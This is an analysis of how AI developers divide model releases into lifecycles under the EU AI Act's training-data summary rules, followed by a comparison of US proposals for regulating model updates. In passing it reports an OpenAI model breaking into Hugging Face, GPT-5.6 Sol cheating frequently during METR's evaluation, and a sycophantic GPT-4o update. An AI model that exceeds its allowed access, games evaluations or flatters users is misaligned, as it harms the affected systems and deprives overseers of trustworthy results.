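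OpenAI does not list the later releases that belong to each lifecycle. They have to be inferred from release dates, knowledge cutoffs and the summaries collected in AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by researchers at Trinity College Dublin:

| Release | Knowledge cutoff | Own summary found | Lifecycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 31 August 2025 | Yes | Declared new |
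| GPT-5.3 Codex | 31 August 2025 | No | Probably GPT-5.2's (inferred) |
| GPT-5.4 | 31 August 2025 | No | Probably GPT-5.2's (inferred) |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 31 August 2025 | Yes | Probably its own (inferred) |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 December 2025 | Yes | Declared new |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | No | Possibly GPT-5.5's (inferred) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 16 February 2026 | Yes | Probably its own (inferred) |
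| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | Yes | Declared new |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | No | Probably GPT-6 Astra's (inferred) |

GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 came out between the first two declared models and have the same knowledge cutoff as GPT-5.2. A shared cutoff is weak evidence by itself that models come from the same pre-trained network, because a developer can pre-train several networks on the same text. GPT-5.4 nano also has that cutoff, according to the University of Florida's *GPT-5.4 Nano*, but OpenAI gave it a separate summary.

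It is less clear whether OpenAI considers GPT-5.6 a new model. OpenAI released it in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, but the tracker has a summary only for Luna. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives no definite explanation but raises the possibility that Luna is the base model for Sol, which would make a separate summary for Sol unnecessary. This is unlikely because Luna is probably much smaller than Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* describes it as a model for cost-sensitive work, roughly equivalent to the earlier nano models. A better explanation is that OpenAI pre-trains its smallest models separately and regards Sol as a later release in GPT-5.5's lifecycle. AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) does classify Luna as a new model.

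The cutoffs only partly support this explanation. *How stale is your AI?* (Jozefiak, 2026) gives Sol a cutoff of 16 February 2026, eleven weeks after GPT-5.5's. In each of OpenAI's three summaries, the named model's cutoff is close to the date when OpenAI's web crawling ended. That was August 2025 for GPT-5.2, December 2025 for GPT-5.5 and May 2026 for Astra. Sol's knowledge extends past the crawl in GPT-5.5's summary, although that summary also mentions data collected as late as February 2026. OpenAI may have continued pre-training GPT-5.5's base on newer text, which would probably keep Sol in the same lifecycle, or it may have trained a new base. The lack of a summary for Sol makes continued pre-training more likely. Continued pre-training doesn't explain Terra, which would need a different origin if its network is smaller than GPT-5.5's.

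A summary that covers a whole lifecycle can also reveal little about the updates. The summary for GPT-5.2 is dated 30 July 2026, almost five months after the release of GPT-5.4, and should cover both models if they share a lifecycle. But the latest collection date it gives is August 2025, and the models it names as sources of synthetic data are GPT-5, the o-series and the GPT-4 family. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5.4 on some newer data, which would be consistent with the summary because OpenAI says only that "some data" was collected no later than August 2025.

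Readers also cannot easily follow changes to the summaries. AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) evaluates a version of OpenAI's summary dated 26 June. OpenAI still labelled the 29 July version "v1" and did not explain what it had changed.

### The missing summary for GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty to publish summaries of training data took effect. The system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, had one sentence about training data, which mentioned public internet text, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) quotes that sentence and argues that it was far less detailed than the Commission's template requires. According to *OpenAI's EU AI Act Statement Skips Training Data*, a minor source, the news outlet Euractiv reported in August that GPT-5 appeared to lack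 the required summary.

Whether OpenAI was breaking the law depended on what GPT-5 was built from. If OpenAI had pre-trained a new base model for GPT-5, the summary was due at release, although nobody could impose a fine for another year. If GPT-5 used the base of a model already on the EU market, such as GPT-4o, the Commission's guidelines would make it a later version of that model, and OpenAI would have until 2 August 2027 to publish the summary. The outside evidence about GPT-5's base is inconclusive.

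In early 2026 the Commission was willing to impose fines if necessary but was still assessing whether newer models had to comply immediately, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. In its public guidance, *EU AI Act*, OpenAI says that it publishes summaries in accordance with its obligations, but does not explain how it classifies GPT-5.

OpenAI's publications since then suggest that it considers GPT-5 a later version of an older model. By the time enforcement began, OpenAI had gone back and produced a summary for the December 2025 model GPT-5.2, but the AI Accountability Lab's tracker shows none for GPT-5 or GPT-5.1. If OpenAI had considered GPT-5 new, omitting its summary would have risked a fine for little benefit. GPT-5.1's knowledge cutoff is 30 September 2024, eleven months before GPT-5.2's, which also fits a change of base model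 between the two.

This is still an inference from a missing document, and OpenAI may just be late. The tracker also lists OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS and its video model Sora 2 as missing required summaries, but not GPT-5 or GPT-5.1. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab said it had left out models for which enforcement starts in 2027, and it may have counted these two among them.

Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* had warned that developers might present releases numbered "4.5" or "3.1" as incremental updates to keep the later deadline. If the inference about GPT-5 is right, however, OpenAI's GPT-5 was legally an update despite its new whole number, while GPT-5.2 was a new model.

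### Anthropic, Google and Mistral

Anthropic's summaries are less useful for dividing its releases into lifecycles. The *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists the model's dependencies as "Not applicable" and doesn't mention later releases. The entry probably means that Opus 5 is not a modification of another model, but it is less explicit than OpenAI's declaration because Anthropic could have taken the question to concern only other companies' models.

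Anthropic publishes a separate summary for nearly every recent release, including Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but this does not make each release a new model in the Commission's sense. One summary can cover two versions only if its contents are the same for both, so a developer that trains an old base on new data could either revise the existing summary or write another. OpenAI seems to prefer a single summary for each lifecycle.

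The Fable 5 series shows the difficulty. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one summary, and Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share another. The system cards pair them the same way. Anthropic (2026) calls the first pair two configurations of a "new large language model", and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls the second pair two configurations of its "latest and most capable" one. Neither description establishes whether 5.1 has a new base. Fable 5.1's cutoff is June 2026, the month Anthropic released Fable 5, so its training must have included newer text, but Anthropic could have trained the old base further on that text.

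Fable 5.2 appears on neither of the tracker's lists. Anthropic may consider it covered by the 5.1 summary, or the researchers may not have assessed it yet. Anthropic has not disclosed whether versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 share a base model. The tracker also lists no summary for several Claude models released before Opus 4.7, such as Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and it is unclear whether Anthropic regards those as versions of older models.

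Google groups its models more broadly. According to the AI Accountability Lab, Google uses categories such as the Gemini Pro family and publishes one document for models it trained in significantly different ways. Such a family might correspond to one lifecycle or several. The tracker still lists many Google models as missing a summary, including Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Mistral, the French developer, has separate summaries for three sizes of Ministral 3, for Mistral Large 3 and for Mistral Small 4. The researchers found that separate summaries from Anthropic and Mistral often showed differences between models in the same family, including when they entered the EU market. Separate summaries make it easier to find out what went into a particular model, even where they don't show which models share a base.

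### Capability gains inside a lifecycle

If the inferences about OpenAI's releases are right, comparing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4 measures change within one declared lifecycle. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) makes this comparison, using GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main baseline because there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking.

A change in safety level is the clearest sign of a gain in capability. GPT-5.4 was the first general-purpose model for which OpenAI introduced the safeguards it requires at "High" cyber capability, the level below "Critical". OpenAI based these safeguards on its approach to the more specialised GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.2 was released without them less than three months before GPT-5.4. A model could therefore reach one of its developer's danger levels during its lifecycle without becoming a new model under EU law.

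The later rise to Critical came with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI declares to be a new model. The earlier increase therefore occurred within a lifecycle and this one between two lifecycles, while GPT-5.5, also a new model, apparently brought no change of level. But the scale is too coarse to show which step was larger. A model just below the High threshold could cross it after a small gain, and another could improve a lot without reaching Critical.

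Comparing benchmark scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 requires more care, because the older model may have changed since its release. According to OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6*, its results for earlier models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in previous cards. Suppose a model scored 60% at launch, a later snapshot scores 63%, and its successor scores 68%. The successor's card would show a gain of five points, although the gain since the first model's launch is eight. Studying the whole lifecycle would require the first model's launch score, measured with the same test software.

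OpenAI also reports GPT-5.6's results as a curve across levels of reasoning effort instead of a single score. This is more informative, but a fair comparison has to match points where both models use a similar amount of computation, because two models set to "high" may think for very different lengths of time. METR's June measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol is no more reliable, because the model cheated frequently.

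GPT-5.6 has changed since its release. OpenAI published a separate system card, *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, for new versions of Sol and Luna, which is a clear improvement on the brief notes that accompanied changes to GPT-4o. However, OpenAI's developer page lists Luna's default snapshot as gpt-5.6-luna, with no date, so customers can't tell from the name which version they are using.

Even with good scores, the gain from a new base is easy to underestimate. A developer can release a new base after a modest amount of reinforcement learning, as soon as it beats the old model, and then improve it through updates. In this invented example, base B replaces base A:

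| Release | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First | Base A, some reinforcement learning | 50% |
| Second | Base A, more reinforcement learning | 62% |
| Third | Base B, some reinforcement learning | 64% |
| Fourth | Base B, more reinforcement learning | 76% |

Scores rise by 12 points within each lifecycle but by only two between them. The two-point step understates the effect of the new base. The first and third releases, which had similar amounts of reinforcement learning, differ by 14 points. Outsiders can't reliably make this correction for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 because OpenAI has not published how much post-training each model received.

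### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission can now restrict access to a model as well as impose fines, Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It began with formal requests for information, the first of which its AI Office sent on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their extra duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes two groups of requests. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies, including companies that had not published a training-data summary, had to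 explain how they comply with copyright rules.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, did not name the recipients, so it is unknown whether OpenAI had to justify the lack of a summary for GPT-5. A company that ignores a request can receive another and then a fine.

The requests may have encouraged more companies to publish. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August and 80 by early December. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with one, but the December list also includes DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. Some of the increase comes from new models and further searching. The number of missing summaries also rose over the same period, from 20 to 46.

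The Commission also responded to safety incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face by an OpenAI model. On 1 September, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quoted Virkkunen as saying she was ready to take every step needed to make companies meet their obligations. Ten days later, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU.

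Whether two versions count as the same model would matter much more in a recall than it does when a summary is missing. If the Commission recalled GPT-5.5 and treated GPT-5.6 Sol as the same model, the order could arguably cover both, even if the fault had appeared in only one. The Commission could avoid this by naming particular versions, as the US Commerce Department did in June, but a retrained version might then fall outside the order.

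By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises an open letter urging EU leaders to follow these requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The letter points out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about their own models, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including how much compute developers have used.

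## 2024 to 2026: proposals for rules that follow a model after release

The EU, California and New York all rely on developers to say how much compute a model used and whether a version is new or substantially changed. Under these rules, an update that takes little compute but greatly improves a model may reach customers without a new report. The four main alternatives are to regulate the developer as a whole, attach duties to test results, approve a plan for updates in advance, or require a public register of versions.

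To compare them, suppose a large developer plans to release an update on 1 March 2027. The update keeps the same base model and name, adds 1% to the model's training compute, and raises its score on a 500-problem software test from 50% to 65%. That gain is almost five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### Regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Such a law could apply to companies based on revenue or research spending, and require them to have adequate safety procedures and undergo outside audits. The procedures could apply to every version a company trains, including those only its staff use.

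The best argument for this approach is that a company is much easier to identify than a model. A regulator would not need to know whether GPT-5 reused an older base, or how to count the compute in reinforcement learning. Caputo (2025) points out that compute-based rules suited a period when regulators could see which companies were scaling up pre-training, and warns that those rules will work less well as it ends. A law based on company size would still cover a company that moves its spending from pre-training to post-training.

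However, such a law would not cover small companies. DeepSeek's R1 cost about $294,000 to post-train at rental prices, so a company could do similar training on someone else's published weights and spend far too little to qualify as large. The law would also leave open how thoroughly a covered developer must test each update.

### Repeating capability tests

A capability rule would specify tests for dangerous abilities and the scores that trigger further duties. The developer or an independent evaluator would repeat the tests on a schedule and before releases, using good scaffolds. Lawmakers could still use compute as a first filter to decide which models to test.

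In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate to require independent evaluations of advanced models before both internal and external deployment. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which registered evaluators would periodically assess a developer and its models and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). If tests were only periodic, customers could use an improved version for months before anyone outside the company examined it.

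The argument for basing rules on capability is that governments are worried about what models can do. Under such rules, an update that used 1% more compute, or an old model with a better scaffold, would get the same scrutiny as a new base model with the same abilities.

The main difficulty is finding tests good enough to support legal duties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law relies on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. Existing tests can also be too small. Cybench has 40 hacking challenges, and on a test of that size the difference between two independent scores near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points. A true gain of 15 points could easily go unnoticed, though it would be obvious on a test of 500 software problems.

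A bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides would address part of this problem by directing the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to monitor trends in capability and by standardising tests of how well models can do AI research on their own.

### Approving a plan for changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a medical device together with a plan for later changes, under a power that Congress gave it in December 2022. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application each time. The FDA recommends that a plan for AI software contain:

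- a description of each change the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with the results it must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

For example, a company that sells software for finding strokes on brain scans might want to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. The protocol could require the updated software to find at least 92% of strokes in scans that were not used to train it, with false alarms below 10%. If the update passes, the company can release it straight away. If it fails, or if the company wants the software to detect tumours too, the plan does not cover the change.

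This lets the manufacturer release routine updates quickly, and it lets the regulator approve the pass mark before the manufacturer has a finished product to sell.

General-purpose models fit the scheme less easily because they have no single intended use, and developers can't list in advance every ability that further training might change. Training on software repair may also make a model better at hacking. Gao and colleagues found that even brief fine-tuning on code could detectably change a model's continuations of Wikipedia passages. A developer could instead promise limits on test results, such as no gain above 10 points without new approval. The plan would then work much like a capability rule and depend on the same imperfect tests.

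### A public register of versions

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) called for a national registry of AI models while OpenAI was still making its first updates to GPT-4. A registry designed for updates would list every snapshot with its release date, base, added compute and results on a fixed set of tests. It would also record when the developer pointed an alias to a new snapshot.

A register would replace much of the guesswork about closed models. Outsiders would know whether the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet share a base model, and could add up capability gains across a series of small updates. Regulators could use the same entries to enforce other rules.

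A register would not by itself prevent a dangerous release. Developers may regard their reuse of a base model as a trade secret, and a false declaration would be hard to detect unless a regulator could inspect training records. Fixed tests become less reliable as their answers leak into training data, so the register would need to keep some test questions private.

### The same update under each rule

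The requirements for the March update depend on how lawmakers write each rule. Suppose they require audits every six months, a full assessment before release after any gain above 10 points, and fresh approval for gains above the same limit in a change plan:

| Rule | What the developer must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation of the developer | Follow its safety procedures and show the auditor that it did | Before 1 March, then at the next audit |
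| Capability trigger | Complete a full assessment | Before 1 March |
| Advance change plan | Apply for new approval, because the gain exceeds the limit | Before release, which has to wait for an answer |
| Version register | Publish the base, the added compute and the new score | On 1 March |

An update that added eight points would appear in the register but would not need a full assessment or fresh approval. Two such updates would add 16 points, which should require both if the law measures gains from the last version that was fully assessed or approved.

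### The pending federal bills

Congress is considering three major bills on frontier AI. Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists that version as pending in a House committee. Trahan has since produced a revised version without Obernolte's formal support. According to releases carried by Targeted News Service, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act followed on 2 December, and Sen. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

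The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), combines regulation of developers with a compute threshold. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its duties then depend on the developer's size over the previous three years:

| Developer of a covered model | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any | No minimum | Report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model |
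| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish a safety framework, have a yearly audit and report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also have a licensed outside organisation assess its safety practices and report at least every six months |

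The bill's definition of a substantial modification fits the March update badly. It covers significant changes in how a model is deployed that require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a feature. A rule based only on compute would miss these important changes because they need no extra training by the developer.

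Retraining is not among the examples. If the March update took a model from 1.2 × 10^26 to 1.212 × 10^26 operations, its developer could argue that the model had the same base, name and features, so it was neither new nor substantially modified. But the bill's definition of a frontier model refers to "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification", which suggests that retraining can count as a substantial modification. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria for substantial modifications. Those criteria could resolve the question, though a court might reject them if they go beyond the definition. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises how little the bill does to set up the office responsible for this work.

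As in California and New York, the developer would not have to report the same update to a model that stayed below 10^26 operations. The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even if better training methods made smaller models more dangerous.

Under the bill, large developers also register their names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but not the versions of their models. The reports on new and modified models come closer to a version register, because they must include release dates and the results of risk assessments in a machine-readable form. They do not have to name the model that a version was built from or use a fixed set of tests.

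*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with the other two bills. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The comparison does not cover how the bills treat modified versions. Under MONITOR, a company with monthly updates would have to apply twelve times a year if every new snapshot needed approval, but could release the March update without applying if only new base models did.

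The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. It would also let CAISI require developers to specify and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing frontier models. This provision is the closest any of the bills comes to an advance change plan. A limit on growth could cover a series of updates, even if no single update was large enough to count as a new model.

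In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as a minimum standard that states could exceed. Its emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months, which is longer than the 12 months DeepSeek took to go from V3 to V3.2.

The Trump administration already reviews some models before release. In *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026), Conner noted that the government had not published its framework for these reviews and that it was unclear which models they covered. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether a retrained version needed another review.

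### Cost, delay and safety fixes

Industry groups object that such rules would be expensive and slow. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association called California's 2025 bill "overly prescriptive and burdensome" and said it could hold back development without making models much safer, according to Kiowa County Press. The Washington Examiner article *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports similar objections to the auditing and data-sharing requirements in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act.

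Fully evaluating every update could cause considerable delays. At the EU Code's suggested minimum of 20 business days per evaluation, OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year would have needed 100 business days of testing, or about 40% of the working year. Developers could reduce the delay by testing an update before its training finishes. A capability trigger would require full evaluations only for updates with large gains.

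Supporters of the FRONTIER Act have tried to answer both objections. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that tying coverage to research spending spares smaller companies unnecessary paperwork. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) expects private evaluators to adapt faster than a federal regulator. The Foundation for American Innovation would likewise rather have licensed organisations judge a developer's safety framework than have detailed technical standards written into law.

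That flexibility leaves developers to write the frameworks. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that all three top companies weakened or sidestepped their safety promises within two years. ARI wants the government to set binding standards.

A more serious objection is that prior approval could delay safety fixes. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days. If the withdrawal had needed a four-week review, users would have been left with the faulty model for longer. Lawmakers could avoid this by letting developers return to an already assessed snapshot at any time. They could also exempt added safeguards that leave the weights unchanged, such as the classifier Anthropic added to Fable 5.

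Fixes that require retraining are harder to exempt, because the same training run can also make a model more capable. Anthropic's October 2024 upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet included training against prompt injection, and the new version also scored 15.6 points higher on SWE-bench Verified. A rule could let a developer release an urgent fix after a quick set of capability tests and complete the full assessment afterwards. If those tests showed a gain as large as Sonnet's, the developer would have to separate the fix from the rest of the update or wait for the full assessment.
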